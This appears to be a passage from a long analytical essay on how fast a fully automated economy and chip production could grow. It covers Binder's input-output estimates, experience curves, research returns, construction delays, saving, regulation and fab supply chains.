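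The one-year estimates from Binder and from Davidson and Hadshar are not fully independent either. Davidson and Hadshar credit the idea of comparing value added with capital to Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt, who did early work on Binder's project, and both calculations use data from the same US agency. However, Davidson and Hadshar start from two years and rely on AI making factories more productive to reach one. Binder reaches one year without such a gain, probably in large part because his model economy concentrates on industries such as construction, which produce a lot with little capital.

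### Weak points in the data

The equation assumes that every industry keeps its 2017 recipe, so a steel mill always needs the same amounts of ore, electricity and machinery per ton of steel, whatever happens to their supply. This probably makes the rates too low, because companies designed these recipes around expensive human workers, with offices, vehicle cabs and payroll departments. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that better-suited recipes, some of them decades old, could raise the rate to between 1 and 2 per year. But the basic calculation also assumes that ore quality never declines, that a new factory is ready as soon as its parts are, and that nobody consumes anything. Binder corrects for each of these assumptions separately, and each correction lowers the rate.

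The tables record dollars rather than physical quantities, such as tons of steel or numbers of machines, but price changes alone do not affect λ. If the price of steel doubled, a dollar would buy half as much of it, and the entries in A and B would change without changing λ. The method does assume that a dollar spent on a product buys roughly the same thing for every buyer. This assumption works well for electricity but badly for machinery, where the same entry can include a packing machine and a precision grinder.

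The way statisticians value old equipment may also lead the tables to understate how much capital each industry needs. They count a ten-year-old press at only part of its replacement cost, even if it stamps as many parts as a new one. In an economy that doubled every year, at least half of all equipment would be less than a year old, and the economy would have to build it at full cost. Binder notes an error in the other direction. Official wear rates include obsolescence, which would not occur if technology stood still.

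For chips, the biggest weakness in Binder's model is averaging. Official capital figures cover only about 70 industry groups, so Binder gives each of his 398 industries the average of its group. A chip fab therefore gets the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of the electronics industry, including plants that only assemble finished parts. Binder also leaves out foreign trade, so he has to assume that US industry can make the tools it now imports, such as ASML's lithography machines, at the average cost of similar equipment. The data are from 2017, before the AI boom, so he had to construct the model's data-centre industry from other figures.

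Errors of this kind would barely change the growth rate of the whole economy, since electronics makes up only about 6% of its output, but the chip production loop depends on that 6%. The calculation gives good reason to think that an automated economy could double its steel, machinery and buildings in about a year or two. It gives much weaker evidence about fabs, because it averages their most specialised tools with other equipment.

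### A constant rate

λ depends only on A and B, so as long as they don't change, λ stays constant and r is exactly 1. At Binder's emergency rate of 0.79, each doubling takes ten and a half months. Seventeen doublings, about as many as Forethought expects for chip production on Earth, would take fifteen years.

Growth at that pace would be very fast but would not accelerate. If chips multiplied only as fast as everything else, each thousandfold increase in their number would take almost nine years, whereas effective compute growing tenfold a year increases a thousandfold in three. Chip-making starts as a small part of the economy, so it could outpace the rest for a while, but not indefinitely.

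Growth can accelerate only if the entries in A or B shrink as the economy expands. For example, if each machine could do twice as much work, every industry would need half as many machines, so all the entries in B would halve and λ would double.

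## Whether better robots make each doubling faster than the last

Engineers have known since the 1930s that the more of a product an industry has made, the less each one costs. This pattern is the main reason to expect a growing economy to need less equipment and material for each unit of output.

### How learning shortens each doubling

The learning exponent, φ, measures how strong this pattern is. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies productivity by 2^φ. If φ is 1/3, each doubling raises productivity by about 26%, so productivity doubles after three doublings of cumulative production.

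Let K be the economy's physical capital as a multiple of its starting amount, and suppose that capital and cumulative production grow together. If productivity rises as K^φ, each unit of capital produces more, so the growth rate also rises as K^φ. At each point between K = 2 and K = 4, capital is twice what it was at the corresponding point between K = 1 and K = 2, so its growth rate is 2^φ times as high. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before. In Forethought's notation, r equals 1 + φ.

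If φ is 1/3 and the first doubling takes a year, the next three take 0.79, 0.63 and 0.5 years, so the doubling time halves every three doublings. An unlimited number of doublings would take 1/(1 − 2^(−1/3)) years in total, or about 4.8.

The table shows how strongly the results depend on φ over seventeen doublings, about as many as Forethought expects for chip production on Earth. The first doubling takes a year in every case.

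| φ | Doublings of production that halve costs | Time for 17 doublings | Length of the 17th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | costs never fall | 17 years | 1 year |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.3 years | 4 months |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7.0 years | 6 weeks |
| 1/3 | 3 | 4.8 years | 9 days |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3.4 years | 1.4 days |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 years | 8 minutes |

Real factories can't double as fast as the bottom rows show, since laying a foundation takes longer than eight minutes. The equation allows such speeds because in it new machines start work the moment their owners pay for them, and ore, land and sunlight never run out. In reality, construction time would limit how short the doubling time could get, and growth would slow as the economy neared the limits of its energy and materials.

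Davidson and Hadshar guess that the fastest plausible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Their extrapolation of learning gives a shorter time, a few hours in the middle case. It runs from the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far to 100 trillion, an increase of nine orders of magnitude. But its initial one-year doubling time applies to all the factories and infrastructure that robots need, and the world already has a great deal of those. With the five orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for chip production, the same learning rate would bring the doubling time down to about a week.

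### What experience curves show

A graph of cost against cumulative production is called an experience curve. Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double before costs halve, and φ is 1 divided by that number. For most industries they use data from Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), who compared ways of forecasting costs in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. The figures for farming, computer chips and the whole economy come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who studied the productivity of research in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*

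| Sector | Doublings needed to halve costs | φ | What doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 0.1–1 | Production |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 0.4–1 | Production |
| Energy | 2–10 | 0.1–0.5 | Production |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 0.2–0.5 | Production |
| Farming | 2–10 | 0.1–0.5 | Research spending |
| Whole economy | 3 | 0.33 | Research spending |
| Chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 5 | Research spending |
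| Robots | 1 | 1 | Production |

From these numbers Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the stock of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles, which means a φ between 0.2 and 1. They treat chips as an outlier. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching a kilogram has fallen by 0.34% on average for every 1% increase in the total payload sent to space. That gives a φ of about 1/3, or about three doublings, near the middle of their range.

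The figure for robots deserves little weight because it comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not provide the raw data, and Davidson and Hadshar say they have no trustworthy curve for robots. Cheaper robots alone would do little to accelerate growth, since robots are a small part of the capital in Binder's calculation. Growth can accelerate for long only if buildings, power stations and ordinary machinery get cheaper too.

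### Production, research or the passage of time

An experience curve shows that costs fell as production rose, but not that the rise in production caused the fall. Whether it did would matter a great deal in an economy that doubles every year.

Nagy and colleagues tested this on 62 technologies, from beer to transistors. They fitted several formulas to the early years of each series and checked how well each one forecast the later years. Wright's law, in which costs depend on cumulative production, did best. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage every year, came close behind, because production of almost every technology grew roughly exponentially, and in that case the two laws predict nearly the same costs.

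Suppose an industry's cumulative production doubles every five years and its costs halve every ten. Its experience curve will show a φ of 1/2, whether production or the passage of time lowers the costs. Now suppose the whole economy starts doubling every year. If production lowers costs, they will halve in less than two years, and seventeen doublings will take about 3.4 years. If costs fall with time instead, they will still take ten years to halve, and the seventeen doublings will take about eleven years, not far from the seventeen years they would take with no progress.

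Other evidence suggests that production explains only part of the pattern. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites an analysis of military products in the Second World War, which found that experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Wartime is a good test because governments ordered huge quantities at short notice, so production did not grow as smoothly as usual. In peacetime, causation can also run the other way, because a product that gets cheaper for some other reason will sell more, as Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) point out in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* They also cite technologies that improved substantially while little production experience accumulated.

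Part of the effect may come from larger plants and longer production runs. Nagy and colleagues found that yearly production alone forecast costs almost as well as cumulative production, which suggests that economies of scale matter. These savings may run out once an industry has built plants of the most efficient size, because further growth then means building more of the same plants.

However, "time" in these formulas stands for everything that improves a product from outside its own industry, such as basic science and better materials. If AI sped up all of that research, the time trend would speed up too. So the evidence doesn't limit an automated economy to the slower case, but it does imply that φ depends on how well AI can do research as well as on how many machines it builds.

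### From single products to a whole economy

Product cost curves can't be applied to all products at once. Nagy and colleagues adjusted costs for inflation, so a falling cost in their data means a product became cheaper relative to other things, and not all products can do that at once. The data also over-represent technologies that were growing, since few of the 62 ever saw a large fall in yearly production.

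There is little direct evidence for entire economies. *Technological knowledge progress* applied the same laws to 1995–2017 data from 66 developing and emerging countries. It estimated that a larger economy improved faster, but that accumulated learning slowed progress.

Uneven progress would also limit acceleration. Suppose buildings make up a third of an economy's capital and never become cheaper to build, while all other capital eventually costs almost nothing. The economy would need about a third as much capital for the same output, so its growth rate could at most triple. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one type of capital with a poor experience curve could hold back the rest if nothing could replace it.

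Experience would also take longer to lower costs in old industries such as steel and cement. If steel output has grown by 3% a year for a long time, all the steel ever made equals about 33 years of current production. If output then began doubling every year, the industry would make that much again in about four and a half years, when its yearly output would be 24 times the starting level. Experience, measured by total steel ever made, would have doubled only once while yearly output doubled more than four times. After that, the two would grow at nearly the same pace. Humanoid robots have almost no production history, so their costs could fall from the first year.

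### Seventy years of slower self-reproduction

The strongest evidence against a positive φ comes from Binder's own calculations. He repeated his estimate of the self-reproduction rate with historical US input-output tables, which go back to 1947. He assumed free labour in every year and found that the rate has more than halved since then. Excluding offices and other things that only human workers need from the calculation does not reverse the trend.

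The US economy grew severalfold over those seventy years, and its technology improved greatly. If scale and experience automatically made capital reproduce faster, the rate should have risen. Taken at face value, the tables imply a negative φ.

Binder's explanation is that most progress in manufacturing saved labour by using more machinery. In his example, a steel mill in 1947 employs fifty workers, while one in 2017 employs five but uses more capital per ton of steel. When workers are expensive, the newer mill is cheaper to run. But if robots can do all the work cheaply, capital limits growth, and the newer mill needs more of it per ton.

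This affects the experience curves too. Product costs include wages, so part of the measured fall in costs came from employing fewer people, which would help only a little in an automated economy. The economy-wide estimate of 1/3 has the same problem because it uses total factor productivity, which counts savings of labour and capital together.

Some progress does save capital. Binder cites research by Ulrich Doraszelski and Jordi Jaumandreu suggesting that about half of technological change in manufacturing saved only labour and the rest raised output from all inputs. If only the second half counted, φ would fall from 1/3 to about 1/6, and seventeen doublings would take about eight years instead of five. Growth would still accelerate, but the gain from each doubling would be smaller, and scarcer resources could cancel it more easily.

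The fall since 1947 is therefore weaker evidence against acceleration than it first appears. While interest rates were low and wages kept rising, businesses had little reason to look for ways to build factories with less capital. In an economy that doubled every year, tying up capital would be extremely costly, so AI researchers would have strong reason to economise on it. But we can't tell from the historical record how much they would achieve, because nobody has researched this on a large scale.

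### Gains from changing recipes

Binder replies to his own historical finding that an automated economy would not have to use the methods of 2017. Cheap robot labour would make some abandoned recipes attractive again. He also considers four ways to change present-day methods without inventing anything:

- Firms could drop everything that exists only for human workers.
- AI managers could bring average plants closer to the best ones.
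- Builders could make equipment cheaper and less durable. At a doubling time of one year, the economy would grow about a billionfold during the life of a thirty-year machine, so most of that life would be worth very little.
- Industries could use more robot labour and less specialised machinery.

For the older methods, Binder had a computer choose the cheapest recipe for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. He judged that only 97 of the 398 industries made products similar enough to compare with earlier decades. The rates below assume that plants run day and night and that construction delays are shortened, and they include the cost of robots and computing.

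| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes of 2017 | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Recipes of 2017, without what only people need | 0.88 | 9 months |
| All four changes | 1.28–1.41 | 6–7 months |
| Older recipes where the comparison is most reliable, without what only people need | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older recipes for all comparable products, with better management and less durable equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 5 months |

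Binder's estimate of 1 to 2 per year rests on these results. He is most confident about removing what only people need. The upper figures for less durable equipment rely on the AI model Claude's estimates of how far engineers could reduce the capital in each type of machine or building. Those estimates are not based on measurements. The effect of using more robot labour is also uncertain, because economists have studied how businesses respond to small changes in wages, whereas Binder assumes that labour costs fall by more than 90%. The older tables don't directly help with chips, because nobody in 1947 knew how to make them. Fabs would benefit only from cheaper steel, buildings and power.

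Even if all the gains are real, they come only once. When every industry has switched to the best existing recipe, the growth rate is constant again, though higher, and r returns to 1. At a growth rate of 1.5 per year, seventeen doublings would take about eight years instead of seventeen, but the last would take as long as the first. Doublings would get shorter during the switch, which could look like the start of sustained acceleration, but only new methods could keep shortening them afterward.

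### When output pays for research

New methods usually come from research, so the question becomes whether a growing economy can pay for enough of it. An earlier version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* describes the difficulty with the equation

growth rate of productivity = αS/A^β,

where S is research effort, A is the level of productivity, α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. For the US economy since 1930, β is about 3.4. Once productivity has doubled, the same researchers can raise it by only about a tenth as many percent per year as before. To double productivity again, total research effort must double 3.4 times, so φ is 1/3.4, or about 0.29. Davidson and Hadshar round this to three doublings.

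They assume that total research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots doubles. This seems plausible for an economy in which AI does the research. If chip owners always use the same share of their chips for research, twice as many chips will provide about twice as much research.

A simple version with one industry shows what this does to growth. Suppose that doubling the capital multiplies output by 2^a before any improvement in methods, and that a fixed share of output pays for research. Then

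r = a + 1/β.

With a fixed workforce, a is about 0.35, so r is about 0.64 and growth can't accelerate. If robots can do all the work, a is 1 and r is about 1.29. Automation provides most of the increase in r, so growth can start accelerating without research getting any easier.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues develop a much more general model with many research sectors. In its technological feedback loop, progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. Better chips, for example, could help people design better software. In its economic feedback loop, higher output pays for more research, which raises output again. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research. In a plainer version of this condition, from an article in World Commerce Review, each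 dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

In their simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the equations reach infinite growth within six years. They also find that work AI can't yet do doesn't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. With chip production alone, though, nearly all the extra research would have to come from the economic loop.

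*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows why that loop is so important. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether a technology's progress would accelerate if outside research inputs stayed fixed. In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, it would not, because the difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the help from old ones. For AI software, they estimate that progress would accelerate only if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%, though it appears to be rising. So methods for making steel or machinery can improve faster and faster only if the economy keeps increasing the research behind them.

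The extrapolation also goes far beyond the conditions of past research. In the US economy, research effort has taken more than a decade to double, while an automated economy would double it every year and later perhaps every few months. AI researchers can work faster than people, but testing whether a furnace lining survives two years of use takes two years unless someone finds a reliable shortcut. Twice as many researchers may also do less than twice as much useful work if they repeat each other's experiments. Either problem would make φ smaller than 0.29.

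### Harder ideas and steady growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom and colleagues, found the same decline in research productivity in almost every area it examined. Keeping up with Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the economy as a whole, the paper estimated that research effort must double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

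This finding is compatible with acceleration, since the φ of 0.29 already includes it, but it means that most of the extra research in a growing economy would go towards offsetting the rising difficulty. It also explains why growth has stayed steady even though research effort has increased for decades.

Other economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) used US census and patent records and found that patents per dollar of research rose among all US firms between 1977 and 2017, and so did the number of breakthrough patents. Sales per worker grew faster at firms whose patents increased, and this relationship did not weaken. The growth that patents do not explain declined. A separate study of census data found that the returns to research in manufacturing rose sharply from 1976 to 2018, while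 research results became obsolete more quickly, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025).

If these economists are right, research may be more productive than a β of 3.4 implies, and φ could be higher. But patents cover only some ideas, and counting them does not measure how much each one lowers the cost of a machine. Fort and colleagues also report that innovation moved towards information and professional services, which does not help chip production. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s.

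Both sides agree that growth did not accelerate. In data from Fort and colleagues, real research spending has roughly tripled since 1977, yet sales per worker have grown at a fairly steady rate. This does not refute Forethought, because the one-industry equation predicts no acceleration as long as people remain essential. But it also means nobody could have observed the proposed mechanism at work in any modern period. Fort and colleagues suggest that slower spread of ideas between firms, regulation or some other obstacle may have held growth back. If so, more research alone might not speed it up.

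## Construction delays, saving and permission to build

A factory produces nothing until it is ready to run, but in most of the equations so far, new machines start work as soon as their owners pay for them. Ignoring this delay makes little difference when an economy grows by 3% a year, but a large one when it doubles every few months.

### How a delay weakens acceleration

Suppose each unit of working capital produces a units of new capital per year, and new capital takes τ years to come into use. The capital that starts work today then comes from the output of τ years ago, so

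dK/dt = aK(t − τ).

If capital grows at a steady rate λ, the stock τ years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(λτ). Substituting this gives

λe^(λτ) = a.

Without a delay, λ equals a. With a half-year delay and a equal to 1, λ is about 0.70 per year. Making capital ten times as productive raises λ only to about 2.65 per year. The table shows how long capital takes to double.

| Capital's yearly productivity, a | No delay | One-month delay | Half-year delay |
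|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 days | 273 days | 360 days |
| 10 | 25 days | 42 days | 95 days |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 13 days | 44 days |

Without a construction delay, each tenfold gain in productivity makes doublings ten times as fast. With a half-year delay, the first tenfold gain makes them 3.8 times as fast, and the next makes them only another 2.2 times as fast. The gains shrink because the rest of the economy grows while a factory is being built. That growth hardly reduces the factory's share of total capital when the economy is slow, but in a very fast economy everything else has grown many times over by the time the factory opens, so it adds little.

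Doublings keep getting shorter as long as productivity rises, but the effect weakens if the construction delay stays the same. Doubling productivity doubles the growth rate only if the delay also halves. In the earlier example with a learning exponent of 1/3, the seventeenth doubling took nine days. To double that fast with a half-year delay, capital would have to be more than a million times as productive as with no delay. With a two-week delay, it would have to be only about three times as productive. How far growth can accelerate therefore depends heavily on how much an automated economy can shorten construction.

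### How long construction takes

Most factories take one to two years to build, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, but Tesla built its car factory in Shanghai in 168 days. Standard machinery arrives within weeks of an order, while some specialised equipment takes more than a year. Binder thinks that robot crews working day and night could put up industrial buildings in three to six months.

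The delay that matters for growth is only about half the construction time, because builders add materials throughout the project. If a factory takes six months to build, its foundations sit unused for nearly six months, but the last pipes and cables are in use almost immediately.

Binder's basic model uses one average delay for buildings, which make up about half of all capital, and another for everything else. The table gives annual growth rates for an economy that runs its plants day and night, as in wartime. These rates account for the cost of robots and computing.

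| Average delay for equipment | Buildings: no delay | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| About 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even if buildings took four years to finish, which means an average delay of two years, the economy could still double about every 17 months. Ordinary construction times therefore slow growth but do not come close to stopping it.

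For the main estimate, Binder assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and also allows for costlier minerals and a switch away from fossil fuels. Together these lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.59, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. The delays account for the drop from 0.70 to 0.59, a reduction of about 16%. If plants ran every hour of the week, the economy would grow faster and, as the delay equation predicts, the same delays would reduce its growth rate by a larger share, about 21%, from 1.20 to 0.95.

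A later, more detailed version gives each industry its own delays and adds time for testing and starting up new plants. The 0.68 for 2017 recipes in the earlier comparison of production methods comes from this version. It assumes that regulators take no time and that nobody waits in a queue for equipment. A power transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, but buyers now wait years for one. Leaving out the queue is reasonable once transformer makers are growing as fast as their customers, but much less so for the first years, when everyone would be ordering at once.

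Some steps would take time however many robots worked on them. Precast concrete parts cure for about two weeks. Furnace linings also have to cure, new catalysts need conditioning, and the living cells used to make some drugs take 30 to 60 days to grow. Chip factories have slow steps too. Almost all these waits are short compared with a one-year doubling time, so they would matter little at first. They would matter much more if doubling times fell to a few weeks, although builders could avoid some of them, for example by using steel instead of concrete.

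### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

These growth rates apply only once the economy has shifted toward machinery, metals and buildings. Binder models this transition with 71 industries and a planner who decides at every moment where to invest. The model holds household consumption at today's level and limits each industry's output to what its existing capital can produce.

In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Machinery makes up only about 1% of US output, so doubling it takes a small share of the economy's resources. Electricity and other utilities expand slowly because they are already a large industry and need a lot of capital per unit of output. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every other industry needs energy.

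The next table shows how many years utilities take to reach each level after full automation starts. The figures account for the cost of robots and computing but not for construction delays.

| How intensively plants run | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Emergency, day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Under emergency operation, the three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. Growth speeds up because a growing share of the economy is making things that help it grow, although no production method has improved. Once the mix has settled, every doubling takes the same time, about a year, so the true r for this economy is 1. An r calculated before then would be too high, at about 1.8 from the first two doublings and about 1.35 from the second and third.

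The same would happen to chip production. If investors moved factories, power and skilled engineers from other industries into chips, the first few doublings of output could come faster and faster even without any lasting feedback.

Construction delays lengthen the transition too. The first doubling of utilities under emergency operation takes around four years instead of 2.4 if construction delays average six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment. Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people still need most of them, and much of the rest is housing, which has little use in building factories.

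Utilities are already struggling to supply enough electricity for data centres. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* describes hundreds of planned centres that would each need more than 300 megawatts and often take two or three years to build. Utilities have never had to add supply on that scale so quickly, and they are used to flat demand.

A real transition would probably start more slowly than the model's, because no planner would direct it. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machinery and construction workers, so at first prices of physical goods would rise and more people might work in factories. However, companies may have built many robots and robot factories before AI can do all the work, which would give the transition a head start.

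### Saving and demand

The growth rates also assume that the owners reinvest everything. Consuming a constant share of output instead would reduce a in the delay equation by that share. Growth would fall by a smaller proportion, because the delay reduces growth less when growth is slower. With a half-year delay, reinvesting only half of output lowers λ from 0.70 to 0.41 when a is 1, and from 2.65 to 1.92 when a is 10.

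Consuming a constant share does not change r. But if people consumed a growing share as they became richer, each doubling would take longer than it otherwise would, which could cancel some or all of the gain from better technology.

To estimate how much people would save, *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard model by the economist Frank Ramsey. A planner chooses between consuming now and consuming more later, and the best growth rate is

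g = (λ − ρ)/η.

Here λ is the growth rate with full reinvestment, ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A survey of more than 200 economists found an average η of 1.35. Binder's results correspond to an η of about 1.5 and a ρ of about 0.1 per year, a heavy discount that would suit a world where people expect upheaval. These values lower the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32 per year, so the economy doubles every 2.2 years instead of every 1.2.

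In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Half of 0.79 would give a similar figure, before any allowance for delays or scarcer resources. Half of 0.59 gives about 28 months. In either case, consumption would double as often as output, so living standards could keep rising while the economy grew.

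Saving matters less during the transition. Under emergency operation without construction delays, capping investment at half of output lengthens the first doubling of utilities only from 2.4 years to 2.6, and a 30% cap lengthens it to 3.8. Investing more than about 70% doesn't speed it up further, because the makers of machinery and buildings can't expand any faster. With an investment share of 50% and a half-year construction delay, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

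A common objection is that people would not want so much output, so nobody would pay for the factories. After seventeen doublings, an economy would produce about 130,000 times its original output, and households could hardly use that many cars and kitchens.

For the first several years, though, most buyers would be other businesses. Steel mills would sell to machinery makers, who would sell to builders of power stations and more steel mills. People would also want far more than they have now. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new products that cheap production would make possible.

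These replies are convincing for the early doublings but weaker for later ones. A tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings. Investment can continue after that, but a steel mill is a good investment only if someone eventually wants the products made from its steel. If people expected to have everything they wanted within a few years, they would have little reason to finance more factories.

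Rivalry between states could keep demand growing for longer, because there is no obvious point at which a government has enough military power. When industry doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead has four times the production of its rival. Countries would also compete on saving, since neither government could safely let its people consume much more than its rival's did. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 per year. One reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces more than twice as much as the second.

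That pressure would last only as long as the rivalry, and it would weaken if the two sides agreed to a treaty both could verify or if one of them won. Growth through all seventeen doublings therefore depends on someone still wanting more industry long after most people are rich, whether for its own sake, for military power or to run more AI.

### Permits and restraint

Forethought's 80% figure excludes regulation, but a forecast of what would actually happen has to include it. Different rules can delay growth, slow it or cap it.

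Waiting for a permit ties up little capital if the wait comes before construction begins. Companies that can plan ahead could apply early, so the wait would delay the first factories without slowing later growth. But planning ahead is hard in an economy that doubles every year. If approval takes four years, companies must apply now for plants that will serve an economy sixteen times as large as today's.

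A fixed number of yearly approvals would be a much tighter limit. If regulators can review only 20 power stations a year, the economy adds 20 a year however many robots it has, and each doubling of the total takes twice as long as the one before. AI could help regulators review more applications, but only if the law allowed it and people trusted the results.

Governments already allow construction at very different speeds. Tesla's 168 days in Shanghai is near the fast end, while the two newest reactors at the Vogtle nuclear plant in the US state of Georgia are at the slow end. Each took more than ten years from first concrete to commercial operation, after about four years of licensing. Rules were only one cause of the delay, and robots might have avoided some of the others. But if every power station took that long, the average delay would be far longer than any in Binder's table.

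Forethought's summary of a podcast interview with Binder describes the result as roughly annual doubling "even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation". The published tables support a weaker claim. Long construction times raise the doubling time to about a year and a half even if nothing is consumed, and the more detailed model leaves out regulatory delay.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow an automated economy but argues that stopping it would be very hard. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in the next one. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep the necessary robots and AI out of every other country. The temptation would never go away, and Binder writes that "someone would say yes." *Explosive growth from AI automation* similarly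 argues that holding growth back would generally take lasting worldwide coordination, which might be infeasible because the rewards for using advanced AI are large and the cost of training it keeps falling.

In a simple calculation from Binder's transition work, investors put 13% of a country's output into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes, and total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, output still doubles in about twelve years, because the automated industry soon supplies most of its own investment. A small group of permissive investors could therefore still achieve this doubling, but later.

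However, the new industry in this calculation can at first buy whatever it needs from the existing economy. A small country that allowed robots would have to import machine tools, chips and AI models, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. The competition argument is stronger for large states that already have most of the supply chain than for the many small states on Binder's list of places a ban would have to cover.

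Sometimes, too, no authority grants permission for a long time. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that one zone of the deep seabed holds more nickel and cobalt than all the reserves on land, yet as of 2025 nobody was mining the deep sea commercially. It attributes this mainly to unfinished international rules, since the ore lies loose on the seabed and needs no drilling or blasting. The profits at stake are tiny compared with those of an automated economy, so this is weak evidence that a ban on robots would last. But it does show that mining may not start even when a deposit is large and there is a plausible way to reach it.

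Some states could also build faster than others. An episode of Forethought's podcast raises the possibility that authoritarian governments would have a structural advantage. They could, for instance, hold down consumption and override local objections to mines and power lines. Democracies that feared falling behind might then weaken their own rules.

Slow adoption would postpone growth much as a temporary ban would. Binder considers a delay of a few years unimportant, because nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Such a delay is unimportant for the world as a whole, but a single country that waited could fall far behind its rivals. A government might therefore refuse to pause alone but agree to a pause that bound every country.

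Economic analysis cannot determine what governments would choose. Grilo (2026) comments in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The competition argument gives good reason to doubt that restraint by a few countries would last for decades, but it does not imply that any country would build as fast as its machines allowed.

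## Chip factories, and what more chips do for AI progress

A leading fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre for its chips takes less than a year, according to Dylan Patel in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026). Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects chips, rather than electricity or buildings, to be the main limit on AI computing up to 2030. If that remains true once robots do the work, the chip production loop can run only as fast as the chip industry can build more of its own factories and machines.

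### From silicon to a working data centre

Chip-making starts with extremely pure silicon. Furnaces melt it and pull it into large single crystals, which saws cut into thin discs called wafers. A fab then builds circuits on each wafer in layers. Deposition machines add a film of material, lithography machines project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and etching machines remove material wherever the pattern leaves it exposed. A wafer goes through thousands of steps. By Patel's count, a 3-nanometre wafer, one of the most advanced types, needs about 70 layers of lithography, about 20 of which need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

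Packaging plants cut the wafer into chips and join each processor to stacks of fast memory, which come from separate fabs. Server makers mount the packages on circuit boards, and builders install the servers in a data centre with power, cooling and network cables.

The next table describes common practice at each step, not measured shares of the work.

| Step | What machines already do | What people still do |
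|---|---|---|
| Silicon and wafers | Grow, slice and polish crystals | Set up furnaces, maintain chemical plants |
| Lithography | Align and expose wafers, which arrive on overhead carriers | Install, calibrate and repair machines, trace defects |
| Deposition and etching | Process wafers in sealed chambers | Clean and refit chambers, adjust recipes |
| Memory | Make wafers as above, then stack the chips | Much the same as in other fabs |
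| Packaging | Place, bond and test chips | Set up new products, deal with faults |
| Servers and data centres | Fit parts to circuit boards | Assemble racks, lay cables and pipes, replace failed parts |

A running fab is already one of the most automated workplaces in the world. Most of the labour left for robots to take over is building the fab and its machines and, to a lesser extent, doing irregular repairs inside the fab.

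Fabs are expensive to build. In March 2025, TSMC put the cost of its planned site in Arizona at $165 billion for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, or very roughly $20–25 billion per fab. The most expensive machines are for lithography. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, a standard EUV machine costs €170–200 million and the newest type, called High-NA, costs about €350 million. Patel gives $300–400 million for EUV machines in general. Most deposition and etching machines cost only millions each, but a fab needs hundreds of them.

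Patel also works out what it takes to fill a data centre that draws one gigawatt with Nvidia's Rubin chips.

| Needed for one gigawatt | Amount |
|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | 55,000 |
| 5-nanometre wafers | 6,000 |
| Memory wafers | 170,000 |
| EUV exposures of a whole wafer | 2 million |
| EUV machines, each working for a year | 3.5 |
| Price of those machines | $1.2 billion |
| Cost of the whole data centre | $50 billion |

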